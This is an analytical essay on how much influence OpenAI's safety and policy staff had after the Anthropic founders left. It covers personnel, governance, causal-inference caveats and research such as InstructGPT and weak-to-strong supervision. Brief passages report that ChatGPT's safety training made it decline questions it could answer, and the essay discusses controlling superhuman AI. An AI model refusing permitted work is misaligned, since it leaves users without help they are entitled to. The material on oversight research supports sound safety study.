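# How much OpenAI's safety leaders could change from inside after the Anthropic founders left

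## Who left, who stayed and who joined later

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020, and in 2021 they started Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Other people then led safety and policy work at OpenAI. Several of the best known left in 2024, some in open disagreement with the company.

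No one can know whether Amodei's group would have done more for safety by staying at OpenAI. The closest evidence is the record of the people who worked on safety there in the following years. That record needs careful reading because those people joined at different times and had different powers.

### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) called the design "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors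 and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of principles, came ahead of their own returns.

Three employees sat on that board: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other five members were outsiders, including Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Tasha McCauley. The fifth outsider was Shivon Zilis according to OpenAI's current page, but Sue Yoon according to TechCrunch's coverage of the launch. Neither source lists anyone who later founded Anthropic. The company had about 100 staff in three areas (capabilities, safety and policy), and according to a description TechCrunch quoted, Sutskever and Brockman led research and technology while Altman helped with other parts of management.

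OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that it could build the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". But Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, and in 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API that lets other firms' software use its language model GPT-3.

OpenAI still has a two-layer structure, though it has changed. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the company has been OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. The caps on returns no longer exist. At the time of the change, the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company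 and can replace them at any time, and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety practices at both organizations.

### The founders' departure

Dario Amodei was the most senior of those who left. OpenAI (2020) announced his exit on 29 December 2020, crediting him with work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the research direction jointly with Sutskever. A "handful" of colleagues were joining him on a project that they expected to involve less product development and more research. His sister Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, according to labindex, a directory of AI companies. Jack Clark had led the policy team. The founders therefore included some of the people with the most authority over research, safety and policy, though that authority came from their jobs, not from board seats.

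The rest were mostly technical staff. Tom Brown was lead engineer on GPT-3, according to *Tom Brown*, a profile on the directory site NeuronFeed. Other NeuronFeed profiles describe Chris Olah as the leader of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and Sam McCandlish as a research lead from 2018 to 2020. Jared Kaplan had worked on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow, and Ben Mann was an engineer. That makes eight names, although Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, counts seven co-founders, all of whom left in 2020. Accounts of their motives differ. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a Financial Times report from May 2021 that traced the split to differences over direction after the Microsoft investment, and Fortune (2025) attributed it partly to worries about OpenAI under its leadership. The newsletter Obsolete repeated a claim, disputed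 by Anthropic, that the group had first tried to push Altman out over safety.

### Those who led safety and policy work afterwards

When OpenAI announced Amodei's exit, it also made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman described safety as a key part of her new role, so safety came under the same executive as products and commercial deals. The first six people in the table worked on safety or policy over the following years and then left. The last three were at OpenAI or its Foundation in 2026.

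| Person | Group | Arrived | Post | Formal power | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Stayer | 2015, co-founder | Chief scientist; co-head of the Superalignment team | Board seat until November 2023; a team with a promised share of computing power | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| John Schulman | Stayer | Late 2015, co-founder | Researcher; alignment lead by 2024 | A team; no board seat | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
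| Miles Brundage | Stayer | 2018 | Policy researcher, head of policy research, then senior adviser for AGI readiness | A team; advised executives and the board, without a vote | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Jan Leike | Later joiner | Around January 2021 | Head of alignment; co-head of the Superalignment team | The same team and promise as Sutskever; no board seat | May 2024 | Anthropic |
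| Rosie Campbell | Later joiner | Mid-2021 | Safety policy for the API, then policy research | None of her own | Late 2024 | A break, with no employer named |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Later joiner | 2022 | Governance researcher | None of his own | April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Already there in 2020 | 2015, co-founder | Head of AI Resilience at the Foundation since March 2026 | A grant programme at the nonprofit | Still there | |
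| Mia Glaese | Not established | Not established | Vice president of research and safety since July 2026 | The safety teams report to her | Still there | |
| Aleksander Madry | Later joiner | 2023 | Head of the Preparedness team until mid-2024, then work on AI reasoning | A team until 2024; no title announced on his return | May 2026; back in October 2026 | |

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. The Preparedness team, also formed in 2023, assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

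Most of the arrival dates can be worked out from what people said when they left. In a farewell message reproduced by Obsolete in October 2024, Brundage wrote that he had spent six years at OpenAI, so he had joined in 2018. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman had been there almost nine years in August 2024. Campbell started in mid-2021 and left after almost three and a half years. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, gives the dates when Kokotajlo joined and left. Leike's arrival date is the least certain. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, identified him as head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) but did not say when he had started. The January 2021 date could be off by some weeks, so it is unclear whether he overlapped with the Anthropic founders.

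Of the six, only Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage were already at OpenAI when the founders left, and they stayed on. They knew the people who were leaving. A February 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2 lists Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Sutskever among its authors. Brundage wrote in 2019 that OpenAI's commercial turn, the creation of OpenAI LP, had at first worried him because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He changed his mind once he saw how many steps the company had taken to protect the mission and how many colleagues had raised the same concern.

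Leike, Campbell and Kokotajlo joined OpenAI when Anthropic's founders had left or were just leaving, so none of them "stayed" in the sense that Dario Amodei might have. They also started with less standing. Two of the three stayers were co-founders of OpenAI, and one of those two sat on the board, whereas the most senior role any of the later joiners held was co-leading a team. The company was also growing fast, from about 100 people in 2019 to about 770 in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete.

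Few of the older staff were left by then. Obsolete counted 29 authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 who were at OpenAI when the papers came out, and five of them were still there in October 2024. The count is rough, since some authors may appear more than once, and it includes Anthropic's founders, so it doesn't measure the rate at which safety staff in particular gave up.

Comparable people who stayed are harder to find in late 2026 than they were a year earlier. Johannes Heidecke, who joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, would have been the natural choice, but he left in July 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also left. Achiam had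 earlier led the mission alignment team, seven people who promoted OpenAI's mission inside the company until OpenAI disbanded the team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed.

Of the three people in the table, Glaese has the post most like those of the people who left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in the same reshuffle. In August, OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

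OpenAI moved Madry off Preparedness in mid-2024. He left the company in May 2026 and returned five months later at the request of Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting help with questions about the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. Neither man said what position Madry would hold. Zaremba has moved from the company to the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, put him in charge of its AI resilience programme, one of four that were to share at least $1 billion over the following year. The programme's work includes paying for independent tests of AI models, but it gives him no say over what OpenAI releases.

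Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then left without joining Anthropic and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he returned as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, with a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Even so, he now has formal oversight of OpenAI's safety practices, which he gained after five years outside the company. Of the six people who left, only Sutskever ever held a comparable seat.

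### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3 and soon afterwards launches its first commercial product.
- December 2020: OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving with several colleagues. They start Anthropic in 2021.
- 2021: Leike arrives around January and Campbell in the middle of the year. Heidecke joins too. Christiano leaves.
- 2022: Kokotajlo joins.
- July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike.
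- November 2023: The board removes Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and he returns within days. Sutskever loses his board seat.
- April and May 2024: Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- July and August 2024: OpenAI moves Madry off the Preparedness team. Schulman leaves for Anthropic.
- October 2024: Brundage leaves, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Campbell follows before the end of the year.
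- October 2025: OpenAI completes the restructuring that creates the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced.
- Early 2026: OpenAI disbands the mission alignment team. Zaremba moves to the Foundation in March, and Madry leaves in May.
- July 2026: Heidecke leaves and the safety teams start reporting to Glaese.
- September 2026: Christiano joins the Foundation's board.
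- October 2026: Three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, go public about their dismissal. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns; Korbak believes that it did, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Madry returns later that month.

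## What comparing the two groups can show

Social scientists often can't assign people to groups themselves. Nobody can order half of a company's managers to resign, for example, so researchers look for an event that split people up and compare those on either side of it. Such a natural comparison counts as a natural experiment if the event split people more or less by chance, and it can then be nearly as informative as a laboratory experiment. The American draft lottery during the Vietnam War is a standard example. Birth dates decided which young men the army would call up first, so economists could compare the later earnings of men with early and late lottery numbers, who were otherwise much alike.

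The founders' departure split OpenAI's staff into those who left and those who stayed. Because people chose their own group, comparing the two is much weaker evidence than a lottery would provide. The comparison can still be useful if one considers, for each difference between the groups, which way it would bias the result.

### The half that nobody can observe

The quantity wanted is a difference between two versions of OpenAI's conduct after 2020:

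OpenAI's conduct had the founders stayed − OpenAI's actual conduct

Conduct here means things like how long the company tests a model before releasing it and how much of its computing power it uses for safety research. A positive difference would mean that the founders would have made OpenAI more careful. Only the second term, OpenAI's actual conduct, can be observed. Even a record of every email and meeting at OpenAI would not show the first term, which is how the company would have acted if the founders had stayed.

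The first term is also vague. It could mean that all eight founders stay or only Dario Amodei does, that they stay until 2022 or until today, and that they keep their jobs or lose them in a quarrel. If all eight stay, Anthropic doesn't exist either, so the imagined world differs from the real one in two ways.

The comparison uses what other people achieved on safety inside OpenAI as a substitute for what the founders would have achieved had they stayed. But the effect of those other people is itself the difference between what happened at OpenAI with them and what would have happened without them. So the comparison needs two estimates, one of how much these people changed the company and one of how much more or less the founders would have changed it. Any error in the first carries over into the second.

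Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012) advises researchers to check whether the sorting was "as-if random" before they report results. OpenAI's split clearly fails that check. Even random assignment can leave some comparisons invalid, as Sekhon and Titiunik (2012) point out in *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments*. In the draft lottery, for example, the numbers were random, but some men volunteered and others had exemptions, so comparing men who served with men who didn't would bring back the differences that the lottery had removed.

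How far we can trust a natural experiment therefore depends on what we know about how people ended up in their groups. *Lines of Demarcation*, a paper on historical research in political science, goes further and argues that natural experiments deserve no more trust than the historical work that validates them. This limits the OpenAI comparison because published accounts conflict on why Anthropic's founders left.

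### Where the comparison can go wrong

The most basic problem with comparing the two groups is that people chose whether to stay. Those who stayed may have objected less to OpenAI's direction. Brundage, for one, had already accepted the company's commercial turn. Someone with fewer objections will probably push less hard, and his record would then understate what a determined critic could have achieved. The bias could also run the other way, because people with more influence have more reason to stay. Sutskever was a co-founder with a board seat, so the stayers' results may be better than most of their colleagues could have managed.

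Rank and number also matter, because a large group of senior staff is harder to ignore than a few recent hires. The founders were a larger and generally more senior group than the later joiners, though not more senior than everyone who stayed. A group can also threaten to leave together, which individuals resigning months apart cannot do.

Judging what the founders could have changed by what later safety leaders achieved may give too low an estimate, because the later leaders faced harder conditions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the best-known disputes over safety date from 2023 and 2024, when the company was much bigger and had customers to serve and rivals to beat. Had the founders stayed, they would have had two earlier years to work in, at a smaller company with less money at stake. They might even have changed when or how ChatGPT came out, so the comparison can't assume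 that the boom that followed would have been the same if they had stayed.

The sample is also very small. A fair coin tossed six times lands on the same face five or more times in about 22% of runs, so even a lopsided result among the six people who left could be luck. Their outcomes were not independent either, because they all worked under the same chief executive, and two of them ran one team and resigned in the same month. One decision by Altman could have helped or hurt all of them, so they are closer to one case than to six.

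Outsiders are also more likely to hear about failures than successes. Leike's public criticism when he resigned made headlines, while a researcher who persuaded a product team to run another month of tests would probably never mention it outside the company. There is a weaker bias in the opposite direction, because OpenAI has every reason to publicise its safety work and people who still work there have reasons to think that staying was worthwhile.

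The last difficulty is that the groups affect each other, which statisticians call a spillover. If half of a class gets a flu vaccine, the other half catches less flu too, so comparing the halves makes the vaccine look weaker than it is. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and has hired some of its staff, so changes at OpenAI after 2020 may be due to the new rival as well as to the founders' absence.

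Anthropic's existence may have changed how much the people still at OpenAI could achieve. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) about why officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it. He said one reason American officials rarely resign in protest is that they have no parliamentary back bench to retreat to. Anthropic gave OpenAI's safety researchers somewhere to go. That could have strengthened them, because they could credibly threaten to leave, or weakened those who remained, because their allies did leave. Either way, their record doesn't directly show how much they could have achieved if Anthropic had not existed.

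### An invented calculation

Some of these problems are easier to handle with a formula. All the numbers below are invented and do not describe the real company.

Imagine a scale of caution from 0 to 100. At 0 a company releases any model that it can sell, and at 100 it releases nothing until it has shown the model to be safe. Let s be the stayers' effect, the number of points by which their presence raised OpenAI's score. Let k be the founders' leverage relative to the stayers', so that k = 2 means the founders would have moved the company twice as far. Let e be the effect of Anthropic's rivalry on OpenAI's score. It is positive if having Anthropic as a competitor made OpenAI more cautious and negative if it made OpenAI hurry. Then:

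net gain from staying = k × s − e

The formula subtracts e because OpenAI would have lost that effect, good or bad, if the founders had never started a rival. Suppose OpenAI's real score is 40, with s = 5 and e = 5. If the founders had half the stayers' leverage (k = 0.5), OpenAI would have gained 2.5 points from their staying and lost 5, ending at 37.5. At k = 1 the gain and the loss cancel. At k = 3 OpenAI gains 15 and loses 5, ending at 50. The table below keeps s at 5 and changes e.

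| Founders' leverage (k) | Rivalry made OpenAI more cautious (e = 5) | Rivalry had no effect (e = 0) | Rivalry made OpenAI less cautious (e = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

When s and e are both positive, the break-even point is k = e ÷ s. With s = 5 and e = 5, the founders needed as much leverage as the stayers had to make up for the loss of Anthropic's effect. If the stayers had achieved only 1 point, the founders would have needed five times the stayers' leverage. If the stayers had achieved 10, half would have been enough. So people who agree about the founders' standing can still disagree about whether the founders should have stayed, because they disagree about what the stayers achieved.

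Nobody has measured s. The stayers did some of their work with people who joined later, so their own share is hard to separate. Their effect could even be negative. Thomson recalled that the White House used doubters to deal with critics of the war, because they seemed best able to soothe other doubters. One colleague who had handled Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. If respected safety researchers made OpenAI look more careful than it was, and so eased the pressure on it to change, their presence could have lowered its real score. In that case, having more of them, with more standing, might have made matters worse.

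The sign of e is equally uncertain. A rival that advertises its safety work might push OpenAI to match it, but a rival with a good chatbot might also push OpenAI to release its next model sooner. Both could be true in different years. In early 2021, when Anthropic had nothing to sell, e was probably close to zero.

Multiplying is a simplification, because influence often has thresholds. On a committee of nine, a group that grows by a quarter, from four votes to five, goes from being unable to block a release to being able to. If s were 0, the formula would give the founders no effect however senior they were, which could be badly wrong if the stayers had often come close to succeeding. The formula also leaves out replacement. The founders would have kept jobs that other people later filled, and some of the later joiners might never have come, so k has to stand for what the founders would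 have added beyond what those people did. The formula covers only OpenAI's conduct, so someone deciding whether the founders were right to leave would also have to count the good and harm Anthropic has done.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes this choice in general terms. When a firm, school or government gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice for longer.

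Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. If state schools decline, the parents who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, may be the first to move their children to private schools. School officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. On that reasoning, the founders' departure could have hurt safety at OpenAI both by removing their own voices and by leaving the stayers with fewer allies. The stayers' record after 2020 would then be worse than if the founders had stayed, and the formula, which treats s as a fixed number, would underestimate the gain from staying.

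But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, because managers listen more to people they could lose. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models this as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Exit is costly, and leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Voice is costly too, but members who have it get a share of what both sides save by avoiding a departure. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that losing a research team would cost a company 10 and that the smallest change that would keep the team would cost it 4. Making that change leaves the company 6 better off. The leaders can keep all 6 if the team has no voice, but a team with a say in setting policy can bargain for a bigger change and claim part of the 6.

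How much anyone at OpenAI could get by threatening to leave depended on how much losing them would have hurt the company and on whether its leaders believed they would go. Both are hard to see from outside. When a threat to leave works, the person stays, and there may be nothing to report. The people who resigned in 2024 are those OpenAI failed to keep or did not try to keep, so judging the strength of exit threats from their cases alone would leave out the threats that worked.

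### Weak influence and influence nobody saw

George Ball, an undersecretary of state, doubted the Vietnam War. Thomson wrote that once Ball voiced his doubts, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, everyone felt that they had heard the other side, and the escalation went on. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. He also admitted that things might have gone downhill faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. The public record would look nearly the same whether Ball achieved nothing or slowed the war a little.

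A lack of visible victories is therefore fairly weak evidence that a safety team had no influence. Suppose a team with no influence would leave no public trace of success 95% of the time, and a team with real but quiet influence would leave none 80% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then found no trace, should raise their probability of no influence only from 50% to about 54%.

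Better evidence would come from documents written before a decision. If a plan gave a release date, a safety team objected, and a later plan gave a later date with more tests in between, the objection probably had an effect. If the plans stayed the same through a dozen objections, the team probably had little influence. Cases where caution cost the company money are the best evidence, because OpenAI might well have done the cheap and popular things anyway. Minor decisions can mislead, because a safety team could win many small arguments about wording and test procedures and still have no say on whether to launch. Thomson noticed that experts in government lost their place in the discussion more completely as an issue became more sensitive and rose to higher levels.

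What happened after people left is another clue to how much influence they had. If they had been quietly influential, standards should have slipped once nobody was there to defend them, for example through shorter tests or dropped safeguards. Little should have changed if their influence was weak. But people often resign because they have just lost an argument, so standards might already have been falling. Their departure would then look like the cause of a decline that had helped drive them out. Evidence from several months before a resignation, as well as after it, would help show whether the departure caused the decline.

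Testimony is useful mainly when it goes against the speaker's interest. Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay quiet on today's issue so that people will listen to them on the next one. Someone who has done that for years has a strong reason to believe it worked, and someone who resigned in anger has a reason to believe the opposite. A product executive who wanted to launch in March and admits that a safety objection delayed the launch until May would be a better witness than either.

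## What the safety and policy teams produced, and how they ended

Published research is the easiest part of the record to check, because papers have dates, named authors and results that others can test. It also shows what OpenAI's safety staff worked on between the founders' exit and the resignations of 2024. In one case, outsiders can trace a piece of safety research into the company's main product.

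### InstructGPT

That research produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to do what users ask. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of answering it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

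*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new answers, and OpenAI adjusted it to favour those that the reward model scored highly.

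Contractors then compared the two models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 first received a few worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

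The gains on harmful content were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT was no less biased in tests, and it usually followed harmful instructions.

OpenAI adopted the method quickly. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API after more than a year of beta testing. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection, and credited human feedback with "substantial reductions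 in harmful and untruthful outputs".

It is harder to say who deserves the credit. Leike and his colleague Ryan Lowe led the InstructGPT team, Schulman was a co-author, and OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT thanks all three. But the method was older than that team. Leike and Christiano had written a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano had considered using simulated ratings for that project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people's ratings from the start. OpenAI had also given customers an early version of InstructGPT by January 2021, about when Leike arrived. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2022 InstructGPT paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out.

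People on both sides of the split built InstructGPT. Those who stayed or joined later can claim credit for finishing it and moving it from a beta test to the default. Amodei's contribution is the best evidence in this part of the record that a founder's research could shape OpenAI's products, though the products arrived after he left.

### Did the method spread because it sold?

Critics can argue that InstructGPT succeeded because customers liked it, and that its success therefore doesn't prove safety leaders had influence. A manager with no interest in safety would also adopt a safety technique that improved the product, so its adoption shows little about what happens when safety and sales conflict.

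Ouyang and colleagues partly conceded this. They used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave better, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. OpenAI's announcement made the same point. InstructGPT at first lost performance on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in.

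The method also needed little computing power. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations per second for a day. The largest InstructGPT needed 4.9 for the imitation step and 60 for the reinforcement learning step, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. The results also fit the objection, since the biggest improvements were in what paying users would notice and bias did not improve.

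Still, a safety team can change what a company does by reducing what it has to give up for safety, without having to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. The tradeoff was real until the researchers found a way to reduce it, and their work gave executives an option they would not otherwise have had.

People also dispute whether OpenAI would have had the same option without its safety researchers. Christiano has argued that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and that training on good example answers would have worked nearly as well commercially. He attributes ChatGPT's success mostly to its chat format, its ease of access, and progress in the underlying models that the public had not noticed. His critics in the AI safety community reply that RLHF removed a real obstacle to selling language models, and that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own version in the year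 and a half after GPT-3.

Both positions make it hard to count InstructGPT as a large victory for safety. If Christiano is right, OpenAI's safety staff sped up something that was coming anyway. If his critics are right, the staff made a large difference, but partly by helping to start the commercial race in which later safety teams had to work. In that case, the effect of those who stayed on OpenAI's caution could even have been negative.

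ChatGPT is a slightly better test because some of its safety training made it less useful. InstructGPT carried out most requests, including harmful ones, whereas OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests. The company acknowledged that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. But refusals also help a company avoid bad publicity, so commercial interest still explains much of the choice.

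Risks that customers don't complain about are harder to address, and people don't choose a chatbot because its maker has a plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. Brundage wrote when he left that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but that relying on them would be irresponsible, particularly for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread across society, or unlikely but enormous.

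### Weak supervisors and strong models

The Superalignment team worked on that plan. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team a share of its computing power and warned that superintelligent AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" (quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), came out that December. Leike and Sutskever were among its 12 authors.

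RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, no contractor will be able to tell whether it is safe to run. Superhuman models did not exist, so the researchers studied an analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. The largest model had used about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest.

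They began by training the small model on correct answers and having it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

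In a hypothetical example, the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 80% right with perfect supervision and 75% right with the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, or 75% of the gap. If it did no better than the small model, it would recover 0%.

| Task | Result with the weak labels alone | Result with the best added technique |
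|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, such as common-sense reasoning | About half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models were close in size | Better, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Better, but still far from the whole gap |

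The students nearly always beat their supervisors, even though the researchers had trained them to copy the supervisors' answers. Burns and colleagues proposed that a large model has already learned most of what it needs in its original training, so the labels only have to draw the ability out. But the student may also copy the supervisor's mistakes. For the language tests, the researchers added a training term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers even when the labels disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. For chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one.

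"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reported its weakest result on the task closest to OpenAI's business, predicting which answers people prefer, which is central to training ChatGPT. The paper concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. It described its own fixes as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real systems. It also warned that its experiments, in which small models supervised GPT-4 as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI, might make the method look better than it is. Human mistakes may be easier for a future AI to imitate than the small models' mistakes were for GPT-4. GPT-4's training text also contained many examples of human-level performance, while there may be no such examples of superhuman performance.

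The paper is some evidence of influence, because OpenAI funded work with no obvious use in its next product and let its staff publish doubts about the method behind its best-known product. A company indifferent to safety would probably have done less. But the paper did not recommend that OpenAI delay, change or give up anything, so the company sacrificed little by publishing it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by other researchers, derived mathematical limits on the method, tested them in experiments, and traced the main ones to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. A good supervisor has to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also advises against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. This fits what Burns and colleagues had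 seen when the gap between the models was large: the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once.

At least five of the original paper's 12 authors left OpenAI within nine months of its publication. They included Leike and Sutskever, as well as Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, whom Fortune (2024) named among the AGI safety researchers who had left by August 2024. Wu had also been a main author of the InstructGPT paper.

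### Policy research and advice

Brundage's teams worked on how OpenAI released its models and how governments should regulate them. The fullest account is his October 2024 farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. In it, he credited his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI has run on it. The teams also published research on the social effects of language models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), regulation, and controlling the supply of AI chips.

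Red teaming and system cards are the most concrete items on that list, because they changed how OpenAI worked. The claim is Brundage's own, but OpenAI had a chance to dispute it. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Altman was among those who commented on drafts of the post. Because Altman saw those drafts, the lack of open criticism of OpenAI in the post is weak evidence that Brundage had none. A company can also red team a model thoroughly, describe its risks in a system card, and still release it the day the card is published.

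According to Meyer, Brundage's remit narrowed over the years from methods for safety testing and current questions of national and international governance to preparing for superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired senior policy people from government and politics, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane. Meyer guessed that losing the economics group to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, might have finally made Brundage leave. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions, and his post does not mention any such grievance.

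Brundage said he left because he had no time for research he considered important, and because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from industry, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. Meyer attributed the publishing problem to increasingly restrictive limits from OpenAI. Brundage put it more mildly, saying that he hadn't always agreed with the company on reviewing publications, but that some limits were reasonable and he had helped write the rules. For him, they had "become too much".

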